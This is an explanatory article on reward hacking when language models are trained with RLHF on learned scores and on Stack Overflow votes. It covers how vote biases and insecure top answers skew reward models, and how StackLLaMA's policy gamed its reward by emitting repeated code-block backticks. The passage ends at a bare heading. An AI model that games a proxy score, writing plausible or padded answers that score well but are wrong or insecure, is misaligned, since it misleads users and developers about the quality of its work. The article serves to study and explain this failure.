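# Reward hacking when language models are trained on learned scores of programming answers

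## How a language model is trained on a learned score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on tasks where nobody can write a formula for a good answer. People compare answers in pairs, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the outcomes of those comparisons by giving each answer a single number. They then adjust the language model until its answers earn higher numbers. Researchers call the language model the policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer to a question.

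The target is what evaluators want from an answer, which for a programming question is code that is correct, secure and useful to the person who asked. A proxy is any measurable quantity used in its place. The reward model's score is a proxy, and so is the community score of an answer on a site such as Stack Overflow (upvotes minus downvotes), which researchers have often used instead of paid comparisons. Reward hacking means gaining reward in ways that do not serve the target.

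Beginners in Python often ask how to remove the duplicates from a list and keep the remaining items in their original order. Answer A is one line, `list(dict.fromkeys(items))`, with a remark that Python dictionaries preserve insertion order. Answer B is `list(set(items))`, with a friendly explanation of what a set is, a worked example and a note on speed. B is wrong because a Python set does not preserve order, so `[3, 1, 3, 2]` can come back as `[1, 2, 3]`. But the worked example in B uses `[1, 2, 2, 3]`, which comes back correctly as `[1, 2, 3]`, so a hurried reader would not notice the error.

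### Demonstrations and comparisons

The process took its standard form in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022), which described OpenAI's InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Contractors wrote example answers, and the team trained GPT-3, which until then had only learned to continue text, to imitate them. The dataset held about 13,000 prompts. To make the model imitate an answer, training raises the probability that the model gives to each successive token (a word or piece of a word) in it. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) explains, training usually leaves the question's tokens out of this calculation, so the model learns to answer questions rather than predict them.

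If a contractor had written answer A, SFT would make A more likely but do nothing specific about B, which would appear nowhere in the data. Comparisons provide data about both answers. For about 33,000 prompts, the InstructGPT team showed its labelers (the contractors who judged answers) between four and nine answers at a time and asked for a ranking. A ranking of four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36. Community votes can supply the same kind of pairs with almost no extra work, by treating whichever of two answers to a question has the higher score as preferred.

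A comparison shows only that a labeler preferred one answer to the other, and Lambert points out that both may be wrong. Labelers also disagree. Those who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which the team considered high for such a complex task. At that rate, a second labeler would have reversed roughly one label in four.

### From comparisons to a number

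Ouyang and colleagues built the reward model by removing the fine-tuned language model's final layer, which produces probabilities for the next token, and training the rest to output one number for a question and answer together. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters even for their largest policy, which had 175 billion, partly because training a reward model with 175 billion parameters could be unstable.

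The link between numbers and comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden strength, r, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When the two rewards are equal, the chance that a labeler prefers A is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, the chance is about 73%, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a score of 3 has no meaning on its own. The InstructGPT team shifted its scores so that the contractors' example answers averaged zero.

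Training lowers a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the label. Suppose the reward model currently scores the wrong answer, B, one point above A. A new label for B gives a loss of 0.31, and a label for A gives a loss of 1.31. Less probable labels also produce larger corrections. A label for B widens the gap with a gradient of 0.27, while a label for A narrows it with a gradient of 0.73. Suppose 100 labelers judge the pair, and 73 choose B because its friendly explanation misleads them, while 27 run the code and choose A. The corrections then cancel, and the gap settles at one point.

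So the difference in reward between two answers reflects how unevenly the labelers split between them, and doesn't separately measure whether the code works. A reward model that scores B one point above A has fitted this pair perfectly, according to its loss.

The formula is an assumption about how people compare answers. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) adds a noise scale that divides the difference in reward. With a noise scale of 2, an answer that is better by one point wins only 62% of its comparisons, so the labels give less information about which answer deserves the higher score.

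### Raising the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The policy generates n answers to a question, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. This doesn't require changing the policy's parameters, but it can only choose among answers the policy already generates.

PPO (proximal policy optimisation) changes the policy itself. In the InstructGPT work, it ran on about 31,000 prompts without human labels. In each round, the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and another network, the value function, estimates the expected score. An update then makes the answer's tokens more probable if the actual score is above the estimate and less probable if it is below. PPO limits how far one update can move the policy from its recent version. The next round starts with new answers. Because each update builds on the last, a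 long run can produce answers that the starting model almost never wrote.

Left alone, such a run would chase the score wherever it led. Developers therefore usually train on a combined objective:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a question, y an answer, π the policy in training and π_ref the model it started as, normally the SFT model. The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score of the policy's own answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. It uses the KL divergence, which is the average, over the policy's answers, of the natural logarithm of each answer's probability under π divided by its probability under π_ref, measured in nats. Suppose the starting model gave answer B to the list question 2% of the time and the policy now gives it 20% of the time. The natural logarithm of that tenfold rise is 2.3, so with the coefficient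 β at 0.1, each answer B loses 0.23 points of reward. In practice, the reward usually arrives once, at the end of the answer, while the code spreads the KL penalty over the individual tokens, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020), an OpenAI study that used the same process for summaries of Reddit posts, gives two reasons for the KL term. The term discourages the policy from collapsing into a single way of answering, and it keeps the policy's answers close to the kind that the reward model was trained on, where its scores have some basis. However, the term doesn't measure quality, so it penalizes a change that fixes a bug as much as an equally large change that introduces one.

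The policy that maximises the objective depends heavily on β. Its probability for each answer is the starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. If the starting model writes only A and B, equally often, and B scores one point higher, then with β at 1 the optimal policy writes B 73% of the time, exactly the share of labelers who preferred it. With β at 0.5 it writes B 88% of the time, and with β at 0.1 it writes B more than 99.99% of the time, although only 73% of labelers preferred B.

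Best-of-n has no β, but it also moves the distribution of answers, by an amount that depends only on n. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives this amount as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.6 nats for n = 4, about 6 for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000.

### Learned scores in current training

This recipe is now one part of a longer process. When a program can check the answer, for instance by running code against test cases, developers commonly use the result as the reward. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a family of large Chinese models whose developers dropped reward models that output only a number. For tasks that are hard to check, they use a generative reward model, a language model that reasons about an answer before grading it, guided by a rubric (a written list of criteria).

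Other developers still use a learned score. *GLM-5* (2026) combines fixed rules, generative judges and learned outcome reward models. It describes the outcome reward models as efficient and steady in their signal, but more susceptible to reward hacking. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published recipe from September, optimises a policy against an off-the-shelf reward model of 8 billion parameters, with a penalty on length.

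A more articulate judge does not remove the gap between score and target either. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training a 4-billion-parameter model on rubric scores cut the appropriateness of its answers to health questions from 54.1 to 26.0, as graded by a separate instance of a language-model judge. Scalar reward models are less central than they were in 2022, but the problem they made familiar persists.

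### Where error enters

The general form of the problem is Goodhart's law. In a 1975 article on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once authorities try to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its familiar wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." (The "target" in that sentence is the thing people chase, which in RLHF is the proxy.)

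Gao and colleagues applied the law to reward models and called the effect overoptimisation. Overoptimisation is the stage of training at which a higher proxy score comes with lower quality as measured by the target. It is narrower than reward hacking. A policy that attaches a pleasant but useless explanation to every answer is hacking the reward even if its code has improved, but overoptimisation begins only when the answers as a whole get worse while the score still rises. It also differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones, because an overoptimised policy may score very well on questions it has never seen. Lambert attributes overoptimisation to the use of a metric that was not quite the right one.

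Error can enter before any optimisation, because the human label may not match the target. The 73 labelers who chose answer B were wrong about the code, and careful fitting will not recover what they missed. An earlier project had produced summaries that its labelers rated highly but its researchers thought fairly poor, so Stiennon and colleagues trained their own labelers closely and reached 77% agreement between labelers and researchers. Ouyang and colleagues also reported that their labelers had not written most of the prompts and had to guess what the customer wanted. Voters on a public site are in a similar position and have their own biases.

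The reward model may also fail to match the label, because it has limited capacity and is trained on a limited sample of comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues tested theirs on summaries that people had improved with small edits. When the edits made the summary shorter, human judges preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time, which shows that it exaggerated the labelers' preference for longer summaries.

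Optimisation can enlarge both kinds of error because it searches for high scores, whether or not they are deserved. The β calculation shows this for a bad label, where a 73% majority for the wrong answer turns into a policy that gives almost no other answer. Best-of-n shows it for a flaw in the reward model. Suppose that one in fifty of the starting model's answers ends with a flourish that the reward model, through an accident of training, scores above everything else. A single draw returns such an answer 2% of the time, best-of-16 returns one 28% of the time, and best-of-100 returns one 87% of the time.

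A mismatch between the learned score and the target can go unnoticed, because the metric used to judge the finished answers may not match the target either. A metric that counts shared text would give `list(set(items))` a high score against a reference answer of `list(dict.fromkeys(items))`. ROUGE, a standard metric for summaries, measures this kind of overlap. Stiennon and colleagues found that it agreed with labelers about 57% of the time on summaries from their supervised models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from the model trained with human feedback. The reward model's own score is an even worse guide, because training raises it whether or not the answers improve.

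## What votes on programming answers measure

Stack Overflow is a public question-and-answer site for programmers. Votes on its answers come mostly from people who program, but nobody asks them to check the code, so a vote shows only that someone found an answer helpful or unhelpful enough to click an arrow.

### How an answer gets its score

The person who asked a question can accept one of the answers. The community score comes from other users, who need reputation points to vote. According to *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* (Fischer, Wang and colleagues, 2019), a new account has one point, and a user needs 15 to upvote and 125 to downvote. Users earn 10 points for each upvote on an answer and five for each upvote on a question. Most voters have therefore already posted something that others liked, whereas an asker may have no such record. Users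 with between 15 and 124 points can upvote a good answer but cannot downvote a bad one, so downvotes presumably undercount the users who thought an answer was bad.

By default, the page lists the highest-scoring answers first, so readers see the leading answer before the others. If some of them vote for it without reading to the end, its lead grows because of its position rather than its content.

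### Position, share of the page and acceptance

In *The Myopia of Crowds*, Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2016) looked for such habits in five million posts and 23 million votes made on 250 Stack Exchange communities from 2009 to September 2014. For each vote, they reconstructed the page as it stood just before and fitted a regression to predict which answer the voter would choose. The regression used a dozen attributes of each answer, including its position, age, length, readability, score so far and author's reputation, all put on a common scale so that their weights could be compared. They excluded about half of all questions because these had fewer than two answers.

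An answer's position on the page and its share of all the words written in reply to the question outweighed the other attributes. Voters favoured answers that were long relative to their rivals, but the weight on an answer's own word count was slightly negative. In the example of removing duplicates from a list, if the correct answer A has 15 words and the wrong answer B has 135, B has 90% of the words. The author's reputation, the number of links and the readability of the text made little difference.

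Voters also tended to favour the answer that the asker would later accept, which could simply mean that both had recognised a good answer. But they favoured it more strongly once a tick marked it as accepted, although the tick shows only that the asker chose it.

These effects were larger on questions with more answers, and the regression also predicted votes better there. This is a problem for training on votes, because popular questions have the most votes and also tend to have the most answers, so their votes depend most on layout.

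Askers relied on an answer's position and word share even more than voters did. Burghardt and colleagues concluded that an answer's score was probably a better guide to its quality than acceptance, which earlier researchers had often treated as the gold standard. The correlation between score and acceptance was only 0.1 to 0.2.

These findings are observational, with no experimental controls. An answer at the top may get votes because it is the best one, and a long answer may get them because it explains more. The team acknowledged that it could not fully separate the influence of mental shortcuts on votes from that of answer quality. It also could not tell whether readers become less careful on crowded pages or whether less careful voters arrive later. It proposed a laboratory study to address these problems.

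*Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman, 2019) reports a controlled experiment with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers picked the most correct answer to each of ten questions about English usage, taken from a Stack Exchange forum. Each question came with two or eight answers in random order. One group of 270 workers saw no scores. Another 228 saw the answers sorted by random scores, which they believed reflected earlier workers' choices. Since the order was unrelated to the content, any advantage for answers at the top of the page had to come from the layout.

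When shown eight answers, workers favoured the top ones whether or not they saw scores. Workers who saw scores chose one of the top four answers 68% of the time when shown eight, and the first answer 58% of the time when shown two. With position held constant, the size of the invented score made no detectable difference, so the scores mainly strengthened the preference for answers at the top. Workers who saw two answers without scores preferred the second, and this result remains unexplained.

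The same study checked this against real votes, using a change in how the site ordered tied answers. Until August 2009, Stack Exchange listed answers with equal scores from oldest to newest, and after that it shuffled them. On Stack Overflow, the older of two tied answers was up to 30% more likely to win a vote when the site always put it first than when the order was shuffled. With about 15 answers on the page, its chance was around 0.45 under the old rule and 0.35 under the new one.

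Even a 58% share of votes for the first answer can produce a large gap in scores, because the leader stays on top and keeps its advantage. Suppose two answers are equally good, and each new upvote has a 58% chance of going to whichever is ahead. After 100 votes, the leader will be about 19 votes ahead on average, compared with about eight if position had no influence. Someone who saw only the final scores would probably take the 19-vote gap as clear evidence that the leader was the better answer.

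### Insecure answers with high scores

Position can distort the ranking of answers that voters can judge. Security poses a different problem because most voters cannot see whether an answer is secure. In their 2019 study, Fischer and colleagues collected Java answers that appeared to call a security library and found about 25,900 code snippets in 23,200 posts. Because that was too many to read, they ran a clone detector, a program that finds near-identical pieces of code, and kept only the snippets with at least one duplicate elsewhere on the site. They labelled the remaining 8,690 by hand.

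A snippet counted as insecure if it had any fault on a fixed list, such as a hard-coded encryption key or the use of MD5, a hash function that attackers can break. It counted as secure if it used a security library and had none of these faults. A post with even one insecure snippet was labeled insecure. This gave 785 secure and 644 insecure posts, and the remaining posts were unrelated to security.

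The mean score was 5 for the secure posts and 14 for the insecure ones. Askers had accepted 536 of the posts, and 239 of those, or 45%, were insecure. Insecure posts also made up 45% of the whole sample, so an asker's acceptance carried essentially no information about security. Reputation was a slightly better indicator, as 34% of answers by users with at least 20,000 points were insecure.

The worst category was encrypted connections, where 355 of 505 posts were insecure. An app that opens such a connection should check the server's certificate, which proves the server's identity, and stop with an error if the check fails. A proper repair takes some work, while the quick one is to accept every certificate, which removes the error but lets an attacker impersonate the server. According to Fischer and colleagues, many users voted for this code, mainly because it was simple and got rid of the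 error. The largest group of insecure duplicates contained 32 copies of it. Askers had accepted 13 of them, and only one of the 32 answers included a warning against using the code in a real product.

The gap between the mean scores, 5 for secure posts and 14 for insecure ones, is less serious than it looks. A test that compares ranks instead of averages found no difference in scores between the two groups (p = 0.97), so a small number of very popular insecure answers probably pulled up the mean. More people also had the chance to vote on the insecure answers, whose threads averaged about 37,000 views, compared with about 19,000 for threads with secure answers. Dividing mean score by mean views gives about 0.38 points per thousand views for insecure posts and 0.27 for secure posts, a much smaller difference than in the raw scores. The insecure posts were also slightly older, so they had more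 time to collect votes. The evidence that votes fail to identify secure code is therefore stronger than the evidence that voters prefer insecure code. The scores also come from answers to different questions, whereas a reward model usually learns from pairs of answers to the same question.

The 45% rate doesn't hold for programming answers in general either. Sampling by duplication selected code that people had posted repeatedly, and the sampled posts had more views than those left out. This suits a study of what developers are likely to meet, but it doesn't give the rate for all security answers. Most code also doesn't handle certificates or encryption keys. In *An Empirical Study of C++ Vulnerabilities in Crowd-Sourced Code Examples*, Verdi, Sami and colleagues (2019) examined C++ snippets of every kind that had appeared in at least one project on GitHub, a site where programmers share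 code. They found 99 vulnerable snippets among 72,483, or about one in 730.

But even rare faults can spread widely. The 99 C++ snippets turned up in 2,859 GitHub projects. Fischer and colleagues took their security criteria from *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* by Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017), which studied 1.3 million Android apps. It found security-related Stack Overflow code in 15.4% of the apps, and 97.9% of the apps with such code contained at least one insecure snippet.

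### Misused libraries and outdated answers

Votes are no more dependable for a less specialised kind of error, the misuse of an API (application programming interface). An API is the set of functions that a library offers to other programs, and many of these functions come with rules. For example, a program that opens a file must also close it. Zhang, Upadhyaya and Reinhardt (2018), in *Are Code Examples on an Online Q&A Forum Reliable?*, searched Stack Overflow posts for code that broke such rules. The usual faults were missing checks, calls in the wrong order and wrong conditions. About 31% of the posts contained a possible misuse that could crash a program or leave resources unreleased, and accepted or upvoted posts were not necessarily more reliable. An asker who runs the code once on ordinary input will seldom trigger the failure.

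Other answers become right or wrong after people have voted on them. Answer A in the list example relies on the order of items in a Python dictionary, which the language has guaranteed only since version 3.7, released in 2018. A voter who marked the answer down in 2014 for losing the order would have been correct, and that downvote would still lower its score today. It is more dangerous when an answer earned its votes years ago and has since become wrong or unsafe. In the Java sample, several of the oldest insecure answers recommended MD5 or an early version of the TLS encryption protocol before their weaknesses were widely known.

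*An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) found that 58.4% of the obsolete answers it examined were probably already out of date when posted. Only 20.5% of obsolete answers were ever updated. The problem was worst in fast-moving areas such as Android and Node.js, a system for running JavaScript on servers. Updating an answer brings its author little reward, and old votes keep the outdated answer near the top.

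Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Exploring the Code Reuse from Stack Overflow during Software Development*, compared code changes in 793 Java projects with earlier Stack Overflow posts. About 6% of the changes matched a post, and in a large share of these matches the post was more than four years older than the change. A match does not prove copying, since two people can write the same few lines independently or copy them from a third place, but the results suggest that developers keep using code from old answers long after the votes that promoted it.

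### What readers go by

Only a small share of readers vote. Most visitors arrive from a search engine, read a thread that closed long ago and leave with some code. In *The Impact of Surface Features on Choice of (in)Secure Answers*, Van Der Linden, Williams and colleagues (2020) studied such readers by showing threads to 1,188 participants and varying the detail of the explanation, the score, the acceptance mark and the security of the code.

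How detailed the explanation was affected which answers people chose, while score and acceptance had no statistically significant effect. Judging by the participants' own reasons, a thorough-looking answer made them confident in the code, whether or not the code worked or was secure.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that voters follow acceptance and rank. Voters and readers were doing different things, and a non-significant result in one experiment doesn't show that scores never matter. Both groups also responded to features of an answer that are weak evidence of whether the code is right. Answer B in the list example would probably do well with both. Paying ordinary programmers to choose between answers, instead of using votes, is likely to have the same weakness.

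### What a vote is good evidence of

Votes are still some evidence of usefulness. When developers copy code and credit the source, they tend to credit answers with high scores. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Supporting Adaptation of Online Code Examples*, found 629 Stack Overflow examples that Java projects on GitHub had explicitly cited. The cited examples had a median score of 16, compared with 1 for a wider set of 14,124 examples that only resembled later GitHub code. Part of the difference must come from visibility, since people can only copy what they find and the site shows high-scoring answers first. But these developers were building programs that had to work, in projects that other users had starred, and keeping the code in them is a more demanding test of its usefulness than an upvote.

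The experiment with paid workers also gives some reason to trust votes. When Burghardt and colleagues averaged over position, workers preferred largely the same answers whether they saw two or eight of them, with rank correlations of 0.58 without scores and 0.74 with them. Apart from the effect of layout, workers were responding consistently to something in the text. Burghardt and colleagues presume it was quality, although a shared taste for confident prose would produce the same correlations.

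Voters may also have some expertise, since they had to earn their 15 points, and this may be why they relied less on position and word share than askers did. Askers, for their part, can recognize answers that don't solve their problem. In the Java study, the largest family of secure duplicates was 65 near-identical snippets posted under different questions about logging in to Facebook from an Android app. Askers accepted only 18 of them, and most of the others were relevant but did not solve the particular problem.

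How far a vote can be trusted depends on what the voter could observe. An asker knows whether the error went away, and a later visitor with the same problem can confirm it. Readers can also judge whether an explanation is clear and addresses the question. For these qualities, a score collected from many people is reasonable evidence, after adjusting for the answer's position and how many people saw it. Votes are weaker evidence of whether code is secure or can handle rare inputs, because insecure code usually runs normally until someone attacks it, and most voters won't try the inputs that make a program crash. Voters in 2014 also couldn't know whether an answer would still be correct in 2026.

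### Fewer questions and older votes

New votes now come from a much smaller site. Programmers posted 969 new questions on Stack Overflow in September 2026, compared with 207,169 in March 2014, its busiest month, according to *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) on KIberblick, a German site for IT professionals. The number had already fallen to about 109,000 a month by November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Many users blame that earlier decline on quick closures and a harsh tone towards beginners. New questions then fell much faster, from 1.34 million in 2022 to 399,000 in 2024, 109,000 in 2025 and 12,322 in the first seven months of 2026, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026).

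The monthly question counts are approximate. PPC Land counted 3,314 questions for December 2025 and KIberblick counted 4,166, though both used the site's public database. The database leaves out deleted posts, so a month's count depends partly on the date of the query. The counts also don't measure votes or visits, and people can still vote on old answers. But a site with a thousand new questions a month cannot get many votes on new material.

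Researchers disagree about who is leaving. *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (The News International, 2026) reports on a University of Auckland study that tracked 24,304 contributors over 17 months and found that those with high reputations were withdrawing fastest. *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (SmarterArticles, 2026) summarises a Beijing Normal University study of seven Stack Exchange communities, which found that on the sites where AI answers best, the share of newcomers still active after a year fell by close to half, while the regulars barely changed. The two teams followed different populations, so both may be right. Either pattern is bad for votes, because losing experts leaves fewer voters who can recognise a subtle mistake, and losing newcomers means fewer people ever earn the points they need to vote.

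The questions are changing too. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes a study of 9.3 million Stack Overflow questions from 2018 to 2023, in which Neha Sharma and a co-author, Li, found that questions combining topics in new ways rose by 3.9% after ChatGPT appeared. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes a reply from the company's head of community, who conceded that 64% of respondents to its 2026 survey visit less often for simple questions, but added that developers report asking more advanced ones and coming to the site to verify answers written by AI. Human judgement may be most valuable on these questions, but they are also likely to attract fewer people who can judge the answers.

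Votes make poor labels when few people have voted. Suppose each voter has a 60% chance of preferring the better of two answers. If the votes are independent, a majority of three voters will pick the better answer 65% of the time, which is not much better than a single voter, and a majority of 101 voters will pick it about 98% of the time. Real votes are not independent, since later voters see the ranking that earlier votes produced, so large numbers of votes help less than this calculation implies.

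The archive holds roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers, and the company says AI developers still use its content to train and improve models. For stable subjects, such as SQL syntax or how a sorting function behaves, votes from 2014 may be almost as useful as new ones. For libraries that change every year, old votes increasingly favour answers written for versions that few people still run, and fewer users remain to vote those answers down or comment on the newer version. A library released in 2026 may attract too few votes to rank its answers.

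## What a reward model learns from votes

The only ratings on a Stack Exchange question page are vote counts and perhaps an accepted-answer tick, so developers need a rule for turning these into labelled pairs before they can train a reward model on them. Anthropic, which later released the Claude models, set out one such rule in full for Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021).

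### From votes to pairs

The rule first gives each answer a level:

level = log₂(1 + votes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer

"Votes" means the community score, and an answer with a negative score gets a level of −1. Because the logarithm has base 2, each new level takes about twice as many votes as the one before. An answer without a tick is at level 5 if it has 22 to 44 votes, level 6 if it has 45 to 89, and level 7 if it has 90 to 180. The team then drew two answers at different levels from each question and marked the higher-level one as better. They skipped questions whose answers were all at the same level. This produced 5.8 million training pairs and 59,000 test pairs.

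| First answer | Second answer | Levels | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 votes, accepted | 55 votes | 7 and 6 | first is better |
| 30 votes | 40 votes | 5 and 5 | tie, pair dropped |
| 44 votes | 45 votes | 5 and 6 | second is better |
| 1 vote | 0 votes | 1 and 0 | first is better |

The logarithm is sensible, since ten extra votes mean much more for an answer that had none than for one that had 500. The weight given to acceptance is harder to defend. Acceptance counts as much as doubling the votes, so an accepted answer with 45 votes ranks above an unaccepted one with 89. Yet Burghardt and colleagues judged acceptance a worse guide to quality than the vote score, and in the Java sample it carried no information about security.

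The loss ignores how many more votes one answer received than the other, so one vote against none counts as a full preference. Given the same two rewards, a label based on a single vote changes the reward model exactly as much as a label based on hundreds.

Votes also provide less information than the 100 labelers in the earlier example, whose 73–27 split fixed the gap between answers A and B. The rule yields only one label per pair, not a split. The reward model can still lower its loss, but mainly by learning features that winning answers share across many questions, such as a clear explanation, a worked example or greater length. The loss is the same whether such a feature makes an answer better or merely tends to accompany better answers.

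The labels leave out most of the information that could help interpret a vote. They don't record how many people viewed an answer, how old it is or where it appeared on the page, although all of these affect its score. Ten upvotes and no downvotes produce the same label as 60 upvotes and 50 downvotes. The labels also omit the reason for each vote, so an upvote from someone who ran the code counts the same as one from someone who liked the tone.

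Suppose someone posted answer B, the wrong one, in 2012, and it now has 50 votes and the tick. Answer A arrived in 2019 and has 12 votes. B is at level 7 and A at level 4, so the reward model learns to score B higher. A comment under B warning that sets lose the order would not help, because the training text contains only the question and the answer. Developers could avoid some of these errors by keeping a pair only when the newer answer has the higher score, since a head start can't explain its lead. But this would discard much of the data, including every pair in which the older answer leads because it is better.

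### Votes as a warm-up

Careful human comparisons are expensive, so Askell and colleagues trained their reward model (they call it a preference model) first on millions of public pairs and then on a much smaller set of comparisons for the task at hand. They did not intend votes to be the final reward. Stack Exchange supplied about 70% of the public pairs. Another 1.1 million came from Reddit, also based on votes, and 1.4 million came from Wikipedia, where the better text was the page after an editor had reverted suspected vandalism.

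The warm-up helped even on final tasks that had little to do with question-and-answer sites: ranking summaries, picking the most sensible continuation of a passage and making several types of moral judgement. With only 500 pairs from the final task, the warm-up clearly improved reward models with more than about a billion parameters, but not smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the gain shrank. So votes contain some general information about what people prefer, and a large model can apply it to other tasks.

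The exact order of the answers transferred less well to new tasks than a simple split into good and bad. Askell and colleagues tested this by turning ranked pairs into binary labels, putting the word GOOD or BAD in front of each answer. The model learned to score the winner of each original pair higher when it was labelled GOOD than when it was labelled BAD, and to do the reverse for the loser. After a warm-up on these labels, accuracy on the final tasks was about five points higher than after a warm-up on ranked pairs when the final task supplied 500 pairs, and about two points higher when it supplied 5,000.

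This surprised some of the team, since a reward model is meant to rank things. They suggested that a model must unlearn one ranking before learning another, and tested the idea on 676 meaningless symbols in an arbitrary order. They trained reward models first on a scrambled version of the order and then on the original. The more scrambled the first version was, the more examples the models needed afterwards, and past a certain point they did worse than a model that had skipped the scrambled version. A binary version, which recorded only whether a symbol belonged in the top half, worked about as well as a moderately scrambled ranking.

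If the same explanation holds for real answers, part of what a reward model learns from Stack Exchange rankings is specific to Stack Exchange. That part remains when votes are the only source of labels, but a second round of training on careful comparisons can correct it.

Askell and colleagues found that warming up a reward model on the preference loss alone helped when the final task supplied few examples, but with more examples the model did worse than one with no warm-up. The problem went away when they added a second loss that trained the model to predict the text of the better answer. They hypothesized that preference training alone tends to teach the model "trivial" features, such as the length of the text or how often certain tokens occur, and that predicting the text forces it to learn more about the language.

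They also tried test results as a more direct signal for code. They had models write new versions of about 500,000 Python functions from GitHub, ran the available tests, and trained reward models to score versions that passed above versions that failed. These reward models were little better at picking out correct code than models that had simply imitated correct functions. In some cases, the chance that the top-ranked version was correct did not rise steadily as the number of candidates grew, which the team counted as a failure of robustness. Reward models easily beat imitation on tasks such as ranking summaries, so preference training seems to have helped most when quality varies by degree, rather than when code either works or doesn't.

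### Human answers and model answers

People wrote both answers in every Stack Exchange pair, but a reward model used in training has to score answers written by the policy. Askell and colleagues tested one way to reduce this mismatch, using Reddit data. They kept the better comment in each pair and replaced the worse one with text from a model of about 3 billion parameters, which they had trained to imitate good comments. Compared with the original pairs, the new ones were a much better warm-up for choosing continuations and a somewhat better one for ranking summaries, but results on the moral judgements were mixed. The team suspected that the new pairs helped with the first two tasks because those tasks also contain model-written text.

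The model-written text always loses in these pairs, so a reward model can fit them by detecting machine writing, whatever its quality. A policy trained against that reward model would score higher by sounding human. The experiment measured how well the warm-up transferred to other tasks, so it doesn't show how large this problem would be.

*Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (2023) found a similar gap in a reward model trained only on Stack Exchange upvotes. A good reward model should give its lowest score to an answer to a different but related question, below even an unpopular answer to the right question. The upvote model's scores did not follow this order. The paper attributes this to noise in the votes, stylistic differences in model-written answers, and the rarity of irrelevant answers on Stack Exchange, which means the votes contain few examples of how bad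 such answers are. Correcting the problem took at least two additional types of training pair.

### StackLLaMA

In 2023, developers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets, used votes as the reward itself when training a demonstration model, StackLLaMA. They chose Stack Exchange to avoid the cost and delay of collecting human feedback. *StackLlama*, the accompanying tutorial by Edward Beeching and six colleagues, describes the whole process.

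The team started with the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's language model LLaMA and first trained it for a few thousand steps on Stack Exchange text. To save computation, they joined many texts together and cut the result into equal chunks, so the model learned to predict the questions as well as the answers. For the reward model, they took at most ten pairs of answers per question, because questions with dozens of answers would otherwise have dominated the data. According to Hugging Face's *Using LLaMA models with TRL*, they trained the reward model on 100,000 pairs in a single pass and evaluated it on another 50,000.

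The same guide estimates that ordinary training of a model this size would need 70 gigabytes of memory, not counting intermediate values. The team therefore froze the main weights and trained small added layers, a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). PPO changed only these layers, and the usual KL penalty kept the policy near the model from the first stage.

The model card for Hugging Face's *Llama-se-rl-peft* says the model is intended to give answers that Stack Exchange would rate highly. It warns that the answers may be incorrect or misleading and recommends checking them against outside sources. So the developers optimised for the community score and left users to check whether the answers were correct. The tutorial says the model would need to be compared with other models before any real use.

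Getting a usable model took many experiments and failed runs. In some of them, the reward suddenly jumped, which looked like a breakthrough on a graph. When the developers read the answers, they found mostly the three backticks that mark the beginning or end of a code block, repeated over and over.

According to the tutorial, the reward model had learned that Stack Exchange answers with blocks of code usually rank higher than answers without them. This is a reasonable rule for answers written by people, since someone who asks how to remove duplicates from a list wants code, and an answer that contains some is probably more useful. But backticks on the site nearly always come with code, so the reward model could fit the votes equally well by responding to the code or to the backticks around it, and the backticks are much easier to detect. Hardly anyone would post an answer made only of backticks,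 so the data had almost no pairs that could separate the two. PPO then produced such answers, and no human votes were available at that stage to correct their scores.

The developers saw this failure fairly rarely and expected the KL penalty to generally prevent it. How well the penalty works depends on β and on the size of the undeserved reward. Suppose the starting model gives each of the first five repeated markers a probability of 1%, and each of the next 200 a probability of 95% because the text is already repetitive by then. If the policy writes this answer every time, the KL divergence is about 33 nats. With β at 0.04, the penalty is 1.3 points of reward, which stops the policy only if the markers add less than that to its score. The first five markers account for more than two thirds of the penalty, so a policy that writes five can add another 200 with little extra penalty.

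### Longer answers

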